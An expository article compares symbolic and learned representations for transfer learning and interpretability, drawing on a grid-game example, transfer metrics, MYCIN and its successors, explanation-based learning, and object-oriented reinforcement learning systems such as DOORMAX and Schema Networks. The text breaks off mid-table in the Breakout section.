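# Interpretability of symbolic and learned representations in transfer learning

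## Symbols, learned features, transfer and explanation

Transfer learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can reuse what it learned on one task to do better on another. Interpretability research studies how far, and in what sense, people can understand what such a system computes. Both depend on representation, the form in which a learner encodes its input or its knowledge. A program can store knowledge as named categories and explicit rules about them, which people can read and edit one at a time. It can also store knowledge as numbers inside a trained neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers will stand for.

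In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) repeat the usual verdict on symbolic and neural systems. Early rule-based systems let users trace a chain of inferences but were brittle in noisy settings, while neural networks handle raw data well but are opaque. This verdict conflates several claims about transfer and explanation, which a small example helps to separate.

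### One room, two representations

Imagine a simple computer game. An agent moves around a room of eight by eight squares and has to reach an exit behind a locked door. A yellow key lies on the floor. If the agent picks up the key and walks into the door, the door opens. One way to write down the state of the room is as a list of objects:

| Object | Class | Position | Colour | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
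| a1 | agent | (1, 1) | blue | carries nothing |
| k1 | key | (3, 6) | yellow | on the floor |
| d1 | door | (8, 4) | brown | locked |
| w1 | wall | (5, 2) | grey | solid |

A single rule then covers what keys do:

> IF the agent carries a key AND steps into a locked door, THEN the door opens.

"Key" and "door" are object classes, which are named kinds whose members share attributes and obey the same rules. Because the rule mentions classes rather than k1 or d1, it also covers keys and doors that the program has never encountered. In *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations*, Lorello and Lippi (2023) adopt the AI pioneers Newell and Simon's idea that symbols are arbitrary and composable. Symbols are arbitrary in that "key" could be replaced with "K7" without loss, and composable in that they combine into larger expressions such as the rule above. Both properties require a discrete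 set of symbols. Lorello and Lippi add that different things should never share a symbol, and that each thing should have as few symbols as possible.

When a neural network receives a picture of the same room, 64 units in its middle layers might produce 64 numbers, such as (0.12, −1.40, 0.03, 0.88, …). Each number is a learned feature, and together they encode the current state of the room. What the network has learned about keys and doors is stored in the weights that turn these numbers into a move. No single unit need represent the key. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes the knowledge as distributed across the units, whereas most symbolic data structures keep it in one place.

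Object-centric representations fall between symbolic and learned ones. They give each object its own record of attributes, as in the table, but need not contain any rules. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, for instance, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a network one vector per game piece, with its colour, shape and position, and the network has to work out the rule. Symbol-like structure can also appear in ordinary networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports it in the activations of a wide range of models, though the networks implement symbol systems only approximately.

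Training a network to learn its own symbols is difficult because the standard method adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error, which depends on how a small change in the weight affects the output. Lorello and Lippi point out that turning a continuous number into a discrete symbol involves a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jump. Where the function is flat, a small change has no effect on the output, so there is no training signal. Workarounds exist, but each has its own problems, and in most systems that reason with symbols, a person still supplies the symbols.

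### Changing the room

A program could play this game using a policy, which maps the agent's observations to actions. It could instead use a world model, which predicts the results of actions, together with a planner that uses those predictions to choose moves. The key rule is part of a world model. Reinforcement learning can produce either kind of program. The agent acts, receives a reward that may come late, and adjusts to collect more reward, without being told the correct action. Model-free methods learn the policy directly, while model-based methods learn a world model and plan with it.

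If the designers paint the key green, the rule still holds because it does not mention colour. But a recogniser has to produce the record "k1 is a key" from the picture, and if it relied on yellow, it will miss the green key and the rule cannot be applied. The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the input is called grounding, and a correct rule cannot repair it. A policy network that learned to steer towards yellow patches also fails on the green key and needs retraining. It might not have needed retraining if its training rooms had contained keys of every colour.

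If the door is then moved to another wall, the rule still holds, and the planner computes a new route, which needs computation but no learning. A policy network trained in one room may have learned little more than a fixed sequence of turns. One trained in a thousand different rooms may cope well, so a failure here can reflect narrow training as much as the form of the knowledge.

Finally, the rule could change so that a door opens only for a key of its own colour. A person can add this condition to the explicit rule in a few seconds. A program that has to find the condition itself must detect that some doors stay shut and search for the reason. The search is short because the records already list colours. The policy network keeps its useful features for walls and movement, but it has to learn the new link between keys and doors from more play.

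The apparent advantage of symbols here depends on the choice of new rule. Suppose instead that a door opens only for a key with the right pattern of teeth. The teeth are visible in the picture, but the table has no column for them, so rearranging the existing conditions can't express the new rule unless somebody adds an attribute. A network that works from the picture at least has the relevant information in its input.

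### Measuring transfer

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call the earlier task the source and the new one the target. Transfer is the effect of learning the source on performance or learning in the target, positive if it helps and negative if it hinders. In zero-shot transfer, the learner gets no training on the target. Taylor and Stone's measure closest to this is the "jumpstart", the gain in initial performance before any learning on the target. In out-of-distribution testing, a related idea, the test cases differ systematically from the training cases. For example, every training room might have a yellow key and every test room a green one.

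When the learner does train on the target task, a ratio is a convenient measure of transfer. If an agent makes 5,000 errors before it masters the colour-matching room from scratch, but only 2,000 if it has first learned the original room, the transfer ratio is 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.4. Any ratio below 1 is positive transfer. If the old habit of trying any key on any door raised the count to 6,500, the ratio would be 1.3, which is negative transfer. Mathew and colleagues define their ratio this way, but they count the moves an agent makes before it begins a run of ten correct moves in a row, and take the median over repeated training runs. Taylor and Stone use the same name for the relative gain in total reward, where higher is better, so anyone comparing ratios from different papers needs to check how each is defined.

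The ratio omits the errors made in the original room. If the agent made 4,000 errors there, it has made 6,000 in total, more than the 5,000 it would have made learning the new room from scratch. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed did not count this earlier training. That is reasonable when the source knowledge already exists, but misleading when someone trained on the source only to speed up learning the target. A low ratio also doesn't mean that an agent learns quickly. A second agent that makes 600 errors from scratch and 540 after earlier training has a worse ratio, 0.9, but learns the new room with about a quarter as many errors as the first.

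For negative transfer there is a formal definition, which Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, take from earlier work. Write ε_T for the error on the target, θ(S, T) for a learning algorithm that uses both source and target data, and θ(∅, T) for the same algorithm without the source. Negative transfer occurs when

ε_T(θ(S, T)) > ε_T(θ(∅, T)).

The comparison uses the same algorithm with and without the source knowledge. Comparing a symbolic program after transfer with a neural network trained from scratch would vary both the algorithm and the source knowledge, so it could not isolate the effect of either.

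Zhang and colleagues also separate changes in the inputs from changes in the rule that links inputs to outputs. New colours and layouts belong with the inputs; colour-matched doors change the link. A bound due to Ben-David and others shows why the difference matters. For a hypothesis h, meaning a candidate mapping from inputs to outputs,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(X_S, X_T) + λ.

The error on the target is at most the sum of the error on the source, half of d, and λ. Here d measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are, and λ is a constant that depends on the problem and reflects how badly even the best single hypothesis does on both tasks together. Better features can shrink d by making green and yellow keys look alike. They do little to reduce λ when the two rooms require different actions for the same observation. In that case, the learner has to revise its rule, whatever form the rule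 takes.

### Four things called explanation

Claims that one representation "explains" more than another are hard to assess because people use the word in at least four senses, which need to be kept separate. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and still sorts models by Lipton's criteria.

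People sometimes use "explanation" to mean that a person can follow the computation. Lipton divides this into three properties. A model is simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably reaches a unique solution. The key rule is simulatable and decomposable. Ten thousand interacting rules might still be decomposable, but nobody could work through them in their head, and Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Writing knowledge as rules therefore doesn't guarantee even this modest kind of explanation.

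An account can also be easy to follow and false. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to imitate the first could use race, match nearly all its predictions and still misdescribe how it works. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. In the grid room, a text generator attached to the policy network might print "fetching the key to open the door" while the network steers towards anything yellow. An explicit rule that the program executes is faithful by construction,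 but it explains only what happens from the records onwards, not how the recogniser arrived at "key".

A third sense involves intervention. A researcher claims that a unit of the representation stands for something, changes that unit, and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. If d1 is set to "open" in the table, the agent should walk straight to the exit without fetching the key. In the network, the researcher would look for the pattern among the 64 activations that seems to encode "door locked", reverse it, and check for the same result. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, list such causal interventions among the tools for studying how networks represent symbolic information. A successful intervention is good evidence about the unit that was changed, but it does not explain the rest of the computation.

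In its most demanding sense, an explanation is an account of why a rule holds. Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from explaining how the world works, and a case that Lipton retells shows why the difference matters. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Someone could read that association off a simple model, confirm that the model uses it, and remove it with a predictable effect, all without learning about the treatment. But whether the rule transfers depends on the treatment. If a hospital used the model to choose whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

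Researchers also disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for readability. She cites a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while readable results helped the team find and fix errors in the data. Her argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, which describes the table of objects but not the picture of the room. Its strength here therefore depends largely on who supplies the table.

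### Three positions and what they predict

Lake and colleagues emphasise model building, which explains observations by their causes and can then serve many purposes, over pattern recognition, which finds features that predict a label or a reward. They argue that people come to a new game with ideas of objects, physics and goals. Their main illustration is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A model-free network called DQN trained on about 924 hours of play, while the professional gamer it was compared with practised for about two hours. Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the objects' colour or appearance, or the goal, would have "devastating consequences" for such a network unless it was retrained. A system that represented objects and their physics might need no retraining after slight alterations. They left open whether that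 structure should be part of an explicit simulator or arise inside a network.

The performance figures are now out of date, and the position has also changed. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, hold that modern networks combine known elements, handle new structures and learn quickly in ways comparable to people, which undermines the old argument that these abilities require symbols inside the system. In their view, symbolic systems still describe the problems a mind has to solve, and networks approximate the solutions. The prediction about colours and goals can still be tested on any particular network.

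In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, work best in the long run. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress levelled off and methods that relied on computation overtook these systems. Sutton lists objects and space among the things that agents should discover for themselves rather than have built in. For the grid room, his argument implies that a hand-written "key" class does better when training is scarce. Given enough varied rooms and computation, a general learner should overtake it, and the hand-written class becomes an obstacle.

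Sutton's history is only indirectly relevant to transfer because it concerns performance within one domain at a time. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 searched through positions generated by the exact, hand-coded rules of chess. Sutton also does not promise that people will be able to interpret what a general learner discovers.

Advocates of neurosymbolic systems want neural networks to recognise concepts in noisy input and explicit rules or programs to operate on those concepts. They predict that a change of colour will require retraining only the recogniser, that a change of rule will require editing only the rule, and that the chain of reasoning will remain readable throughout. Stan and colleagues classify about 45% of the studies in their review as hybrids of this general kind, and these studies report that reasoning is easier to trace and fewer examples are needed. The review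 also found that evaluation methods vary widely and few experiments involve human subjects, so there is much less evidence that the traces help people understand the system.

### Four questions for comparing cases

The systems relevant to this dispute range from medical rule bases of the 1970s to language models that write programs. Their developers measured different things, but the systems can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

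1. What is the unit of knowledge? It may be a rule, an object record, an equation, a line of code or a pattern of activations, and it is the thing one would have to inspect or change.
2. What transferred, and did the rival have the same information? A program that reads object positions from the game's own code has not beaten a network that has to find them in the pixels.
3. What does the representation explain? A person may be able to follow it, it may be faithful, it may respond to intervention as predicted, or it may give the reason a rule holds, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.
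4. What could it not adapt to? For the table of objects the answer was the teeth of the key, and for the network that had only ever seen yellow keys it was a coat of green paint.

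## Rules as explanations in MYCIN and in explanation-based learning

A programmer who writes the rule "a key opens a locked door" for a game usually knows why it holds, but the program contains only the rule. The missing reason matters little in a simple game. It mattered more in MYCIN, a medical program that a group at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, because its builders wanted it to explain its advice and later tried to use it to teach students.

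### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, chiefly infections of the blood and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Its unit of knowledge was the if-then rule, and by the late 1970s it had about 450 of them. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the team had first considered a network of linked facts. It turned to rules partly because the physicians on the project could follow and criticise the lines of reasoning that chained rules produced. One rule, simplified:

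> IF the organism is gram-negative AND round, THEN it is probably Neisseria (0.8).

"Gram-negative" describes how the organism reacts to a laboratory stain. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, where 1 means certainty. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of the organism. It found the rules that could settle the goal and made each unmet condition a new goal. Where it had no rule for a condition, it asked the physician.

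MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces them to a command that printed the Lisp code of the rule under consideration. The team saw that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN explains its reasoning by citing rules. When MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY, and MYCIN displays Rule 037. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection was not caught in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria normally found in the body. A second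 WHY moves up one goal, showing that the family matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. The physician can type HOW to move down and see how MYCIN established a finding. It cites Rule 027 for the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen, and the physician's own answer to question 11 for the gram stain.

These answers are faithful because MYCIN read them off a record of its own reasoning. The record was a tree of the goals it had pursued, with every rule it had tried for each goal and the reason any rule had failed. But a user who asked WHY could learn only which rule needed the fact MYCIN was asking for and which goal that rule served. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in other senses. It could not explain to a physician why a rule was correct, or why it had asked one question before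 another.

### Teaching from the rules

In GUIDON, a tutoring program that ran from 1979, a student played the consultant on a case that MYCIN had already solved, and the program compared the student's questions and hypotheses with MYCIN's. Clancey explains in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that he kept the teaching expertise separate from the medical knowledge. About 200 tutoring rules determined when to give a hint, ask a question or move on. These rules used general terms such as "a rule" or "a subgoal" and never mentioned bacteria.

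That separation led to a case of transfer. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) describes connecting GUIDON to the rules of SACON, a program that advised engineers on structural analysis. The work took about an hour, mostly to handle differences in how the SACON rules were written, and GUIDON was then quizzing a student on the shape of a floor section. Like the key rule, the tutoring rules mention only classes, so they carried over to the new subject. Clancey's evidence is a sample dialogue, not a measurement of what anyone learned.

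The medical rules were the weak point. In one session, the student suggested Neisseria because the patient was 34 years old. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for Neisseria, although MYCIN had a rule linking ages between 15 and 55 to that organism. MYCIN had not yet determined whether the rule's other conditions were met, so it had drawn no conclusion that GUIDON could compare with the student's.

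The rule did not mark age as the medically important condition. Another rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic before MYCIN infers that the bacterium may be Diplococcus. The age condition in that rule only keeps the program from asking whether a child drinks. The two age conditions look identical, and although a reader who knows medicine tells them apart without noticing, GUIDON could not, and it corrected a student who was right.

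### The tetracycline rule

Clancey then studied the rules themselves. His analysis appeared in 1983 as "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", and Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an edited version. The central example is about as simple as a rule can be:

> IF the patient is under 8 years old, THEN do not prescribe tetracycline.

He had been puzzling over it since 1975, when he was new to the project. He knew what every word meant and still could not see why the rule was correct. The reason is a chain that MYCIN did not contain:

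tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds to growing bones and teeth → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → do not give the drug.

The first steps in the chain are chemical, and the last ones are a social judgement that blackened teeth are undesirable. A physician who knows the chain also knows when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child and no other drug is available, stained teeth are acceptable. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or kill the child. The chain also helps explain why Clancey gives the age limit as 8 years in this paper and 7 elsewhere. The difference is unsurprising if age stands in for whether teeth and bones are still growing.

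Clancey found that physicians who followed a rule often could not justify it when he asked, or did so slowly and tentatively. Most rules were shortcuts that had worked well on ordinary cases, and some of the people who used them may never have learned the reasons behind them. Interviewing experts more carefully would therefore not always have recovered the steps missing from the rules.

There is also no natural place to stop explaining. One can ask how the drug binds to bone, then which molecules take part, and soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. In Clancey's view, an explanation satisfies listeners when it reaches something they already understand, and this often means going up to a general idea instead of down to detail. For example, one rule links a low white-cell count to three particular bacteria. A low count means a weakened immune system, which leaves the patient open to organisms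 already living in the body, and the three bacteria are among them. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis this way, by tying each to a step in the usual course of an infection.

An explanation that satisfies people may still be false, however. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule, so a tutor judged by how well students remember would have good reason to keep it.

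Clancey identified three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN lacked. Support is the reason a rule holds, as in the tetracycline chain. Structure is the set of relations among the things that rules mention, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium, which MYCIN did not record. Strategy is the plan for applying rules. MYCIN did work from general to specific (is there an infection, is it meningitis, is it bacterial?), but only because its developers had put the conditions in that order. Below that level it had no plan. In one consultation, its questions about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism and burns followed the rule numbers, which reflected the order in which the rules had been typed in.

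Even the certainty factors were harder to interpret than they looked, because they mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment. The term "significant" also came to cover both evidence of infection and an uncontaminated sample. These uses violated Lorello and Lippi's condition that different things should never share a symbol, but they didn't change the program's advice, so nobody had a reason to notice.

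The missing reasons also limited what the program could adapt to. Meningitis caused by the fungus Coccidioides once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where people usually catch it, because unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician can explain such cases with a model of how the disease spreads, but MYCIN's rules contained only the usual association between visiting the valley and the infection, without the model behind it.

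Clancey argued against including the causal steps in the rules. Physicians can rarely observe these steps directly, and they often infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis. A student who worked through the causal model on every case would be slow. Clancey wanted the reasons stored beside the rules, for learning, for checking a finished diagnosis and for cases that the rules do not fit.

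### What NEOMYCIN separated

Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, describe the program that resulted. They take apart the rule about alcoholism, in which five conditions of the same form do quite different jobs:

| Conditions in MYCIN's rule | What they did | What NEOMYCIN used instead |
|---|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis, and it is bacterial | Settled general questions before specific ones | A hierarchy of causes and a separate search strategy |
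| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Reserved full weight for cases without laboratory evidence | General rules for weighing evidence, in place of 40 pairs of near-identical rules |
| The patient is at least 17 | Stopped the program asking about a child's drinking | A separate screening rule |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Supplied the actual evidence | A link between the finding and the disease |

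The strategy took the form of meta-rules, rules about how to use other rules, which contained no medical terms. One was roughly to ask a question that separates two hypotheses if they differ in some feature of the disease process. A student can learn this as a principle, and it can also be applied to other subjects because it does not mention any disease. Clancey later kept the whole diagnostic procedure in HERACLES, a general framework for building similar programs.

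NEOMYCIN also reasoned forwards from the findings it was given. A stiff neck and a headache could move meningitis to the top of its list of hypotheses, as they might for a physician, whereas MYCIN relied on its user to suspect meningitis. The published example comes from a stripped-down version with one or two rules for most hypotheses, so it is more useful as an illustration of the design than as evidence of how well the program diagnosed.

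Of the three missing kinds of knowledge, strategy and structure got most of the attention. Clancey wanted to avoid what he called the "bottomless pit of support explanations", so the tetracycline question remained the least developed part of the answer. Making strategy explicit also had a drawback that he recognised only later. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the example of advice to ask general questions first. If a programmer replaces this advice with the conditions that justify it, such as that time is short and the specific finding is rare, the program must check those conditions. It will also no longer follow the advice in other situations where it might have helped.

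### An explanation that is a proof

MYCIN's experts could add a rule without giving a reason for it. In explanation-based learning, which several groups developed in the early 1980s, a program instead had to prove that an example belonged to a concept before it could learn a rule from the example. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, reduced the various methods to one procedure with four inputs: a concept to learn, one example of it, a domain theory, and an operationality criterion. The domain theory consists of background facts and rules about the subject. The operationality criterion specifies which terms the learned rule may use, so that the program can apply it easily.

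One of their examples concerns stacking. By definition, it is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. The training example is a red box, of volume 1 and density 0.1, on a blue endtable. The domain theory contains three rules:

- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
- An endtable weighs 5, by default.
- One object is lighter than another if its weight is the smaller number.

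The learned rule may refer to volume, density, colour and kind of object, and may compare numbers. It may not refer to "lighter", which the program cannot read directly off a description. In the first stage the program proves that the example fits:

1. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
2. The other object is an endtable, so it weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table.
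4. Since the box is lighter, it is safe to stack it on the table.

The proof never uses the colours, so the program can discard them. In the second stage it works back from the conclusion, asking at each step what the proof needed in general:

1. Stacking x on y is safe if x is lighter than y.
2. That holds if x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂, and w₁ < w₂.
3. The proof obtained w₁ from volume and density, so replace it with v × d.
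4. The proof obtained w₂ from the default for endtables, so replace it with 5, and require y to be an endtable.

What remains is the new rule:

> IF x has volume v and density d, AND v × d < 5, AND y is an endtable, THEN it is safe to stack x on y.

The rule had to express weight as the product of volume and density and keep the constant 5, so replacing the object names with variables would not have been enough to produce it. The rule applies immediately to a parcel of volume 20 and density 0.2, which weighs 4, but not to one of the same volume and density 0.3. In the terms used earlier, this is zero-shot transfer from one example.

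Mitchell and colleagues contrast explanation-based learning with methods that look for features shared by many examples. Such a method would have to consider a vast number of simpler relations before it reached the product of volume and density, and even then could not justify choosing it. The comparison is instructive, but the explanation-based learner starts with the rule that weight is volume times density, which the other methods lack. A fair test of the two approaches would have to count the work of writing that rule.

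### What the proof does not guarantee

Any error in the theory carries over to the learned rule. The definition allows anything lighter than the table to be stacked on it, even if the table is fragile. The rule therefore classifies a box of weight 4.9 as safe to stack on a glass endtable, and the proof is valid, but the glass may break. The default weight is wrong for a folding table that weighs 2, and so is every rule derived from that default.

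A weaker theory can still help a program learn. Mitchell and colleagues discuss an earlier program by Winston and others that learned what a cup looks like by comparing it with known objects. Its flat bottom makes it stable, as with a brick, and its handle makes it liftable, as with a suitcase. These comparisons pick out plausible features, but the program assumed without proof that each link between feature and function held in general.

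The rule is also narrower than the concept. It does not mention sturdy shelves, because the single proof was about an endtable. In the version of the cup problem with a full theory, the learned definition requires a handle, so it excludes a tea bowl without one. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, accepted the general approach but objected to this account of it. They listed six problems, mainly with how it determines which terms are usable, organises knowledge into larger schemata, and handles learning from observation. They also proposed a different method of generalising.

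More fundamentally, the rule was already implicit in the theory. Anyone with the definition and the three background rules could have worked out that the parcel was safe. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this, remarking that there would be nothing to learn without the restriction on terms. The rule lets the program answer without constructing a proof, so the benefit is speed, but the method had problems with speed.

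In Mitchell and colleagues' calculus example, a program called LEX had several operations for solving integrals and needed to learn when each was worth trying. From the solution of ∫7x² dx, the procedure learns that moving a constant outside the integral is useful when what remains is x raised to a power other than −1. Checking that condition takes little computation. The researchers warn in a footnote that if the condition could include "this integral is solvable", checking it would take so much computation that the advice would make the program worse.

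Steven Minton made this the central question for PRODIGY, a general problem solver that learned rules for guiding its own search. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*, noted that the method may produce complex expressions that are expensive to use. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the condition a useful rule has to meet: the total benefit of applying it must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. For a single rule, this amounts to

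utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of testing.

Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to test at every decision and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, which happens at one decision in a hundred. Its utility is 100 × 0.01 − 2 = −1, so it slows each decision by an average of one millisecond. Two hundred such rules would add an average of a fifth of a second to every decision, even though each is true and has a valid proof. This became known as the utility problem. PRODIGY addressed it by choosing carefully what to learn from, rewriting rules so they were faster to test, and using training problems to estimate how long each rule took to test, how often it applied and how much time it saved. Because learning more rules did not always improve performance, the program needed evidence from experience to decide which of its proved rules to keep.

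### Readable rules and justified rules

The tetracycline rule and the stacking rule are about equally easy to read, and a program that executes either can cite it faithfully. The stacking rule is easier to update, though, because its proof is stored. If somebody finds that endtables weigh 2, the proof shows that the rule depends on the old weight, and the program can derive a new rule. MYCIN had no comparable record, so to turn its rules into NEOMYCIN, Clancey spent many hours with the original authors working out what individual conditions were for.

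But medicine has no domain theory as tidy as the one for boxes and endtables, and Clancey's later view of justification was correspondingly modest. He had once thought of it as objective documentation that a rule is correct, but by 1993 he preferred to treat it as a design rationale, which records how the previous version fell short in use and can change when circumstances do. For the tetracycline rule, this record would include the chemistry, the judgement about teeth, and the cases in which a physician had good reason to prescribe the drug anyway.

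## Objects and causal rules in Breakout

People wrote MYCIN's rules and the theories from which explanation-based learners derived theirs. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to have programs learn rules by playing games instead. Two such systems received a list of objects at each moment and had to learn how the objects behave.

### Learning what walls do

Researchers usually formalise a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. In the simplest version, every state is treated separately, so an agent that has bumped into a wall in one corner has learned nothing about walls elsewhere.

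Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, described each state as a list of objects and called the result an object-oriented Markov decision process. Their main example is Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one marked square and drops them off at another. The description has four ingredients:

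- The classes are Taxi, Passenger, Destination and Wall.
- The attributes include the taxi's x and y coordinates.
- A relation is a yes-or-no fact about two objects. For example, touchN(taxi, wall) is true when there is a wall immediately north of the taxi.
- An effect is a change to one attribute, such as adding 1 to the taxi's y coordinate.

The rules define conditions and effects for classes of objects. For example, if the taxi drives north with no wall on that side, its y-coordinate goes up by 1. This rule covers all 26 wall objects in the grid.

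The learning algorithm, DOORMAX, finds the conditions by comparing successful moves. It describes each state with seven yes-or-no terms: whether a wall lies to the north, south, east or west, whether the taxi is on the passenger's square, whether it is on the destination, and whether the passenger is inside. Suppose the taxi drives east from a state coded 1001001, with walls to the north and west and the passenger on board. It then drives east again from 1000001, where the western wall is no longer adjacent. Both moves succeed, so the algorithm replaces the digit on which they disagree with a wildcard:

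1001001 ⊕ 1000001 = 100*001

A wall to the west is therefore irrelevant to driving east. After enough varied successes, only the third digit remains, which means "no wall to the east". The algorithm finds the effect in a similar way. The first move changed x from 2 to 3, and the second changed it from 3 to 4. "Set x to 3" fits only the first move, whereas "add 1" fits both.

When DOORMAX cannot predict the result of an action, it assumes the best possible reward, which gives the agent a reason to try it. Diuk and colleagues proved that, for one action, attribute and type of effect, the algorithm needs at most nk + k + 1 corrections, where n is the number of terms and k is the number of distinct effects. With seven terms and one effect, the limit is nine corrections, regardless of the grid's size. The bound does not count failed moves, such as driving into a wall.

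DOORMAX needed an average of 529 steps to learn to act optimally from six test positions on the small grid (500 states), and 821 steps, or 1.55 times as many, on a ten-by-ten grid (7,200 states). Factored Rmax, which explores in the same way but represents the state as a set of variables, went from 1,676 steps to 19,866, or 11.85 times as many. These ratios measure how learning scales with problem size and are not transfer ratios in the earlier sense. DOORMAX reduced the experience needed but not the computation, since its time per step rose 21-fold on the larger grid, compared with sevenfold for Factored Rmax.

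The two programs started with different information. Factored Rmax received a diagram of which variables affect which, and two useful features, but nothing equivalent to "touches a wall", so it had to learn the walls position by position. Much of the gap between the programs therefore comes from a relation that the researchers supplied to the other one.

Diuk and colleagues also ran DOORMAX on the first screen of Pitfall, an Atari game, using a program that identified objects by their colour. The agent learned an optimal route after 494 actions, and its rules are easy to read. Under one rule, the man moves 8 units up when the agent chooses "up" while he is on a ladder. Like most of MYCIN's rules, this one includes no explanation of why it holds.

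Class-level conditions also don't specify which object they describe. "A box touches a wall" is true if any box touches a wall, but in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the player needs to know whether the box being pushed is against a wall. In *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Marom and Rosman (2018) introduced conditions that refer to objects relative to the one that is changing, and showed zero-shot transfer of the learned rules in both Taxi and Sokoban.

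### Schemas for a ball and a brick

DOORMAX assumed that each effect of an action has only one condition. That is too restrictive for Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play and scores by knocking out bricks. A ball can reach a brick from several directions, and each is a separate way to score. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) built a system of schemas that allow for such alternative causes. They write that earlier object-oriented models traditionally did not learn their transition rules, but DOORMAX did, so allowing for alternative causes is the more important difference between the two systems.

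A Schema Network describes the screen as a list of entities. All entities share one list of attributes, and each attribute is binary, either on or off. In the experiments every pixel of every object was its own entity. A schema predicts that an attribute will be on, or that a reward will arrive, at the next time step if all its preconditions hold now:

φ = AND(α₁, α₂, …, α_H, a)

Here the α's are attributes of one or more entities and a is an optional action. A learned schema is a template that the system copies for every combination of entities and every moment it might apply to. If several schemas predict the same thing, the system joins them with OR, so any one of them is enough to make the prediction. A separate mechanism keeps an object where it is unless a schema predicts it will move.

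A single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, who reimplemented and extended the method, let schemas refer to the current frame and the one before it. With that addition, and with each ball and brick shrunk to one square, a schema for scoring might be:

> IF this square holds a brick now
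> AND the next square down and to the left holds the ball now
> AND the square beyond that, on the same diagonal, held the ball one frame ago,
> THEN a reward of +1 follows in the next frame.

Take two frames, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom:

| | Ball | Brick b1 | Brick b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
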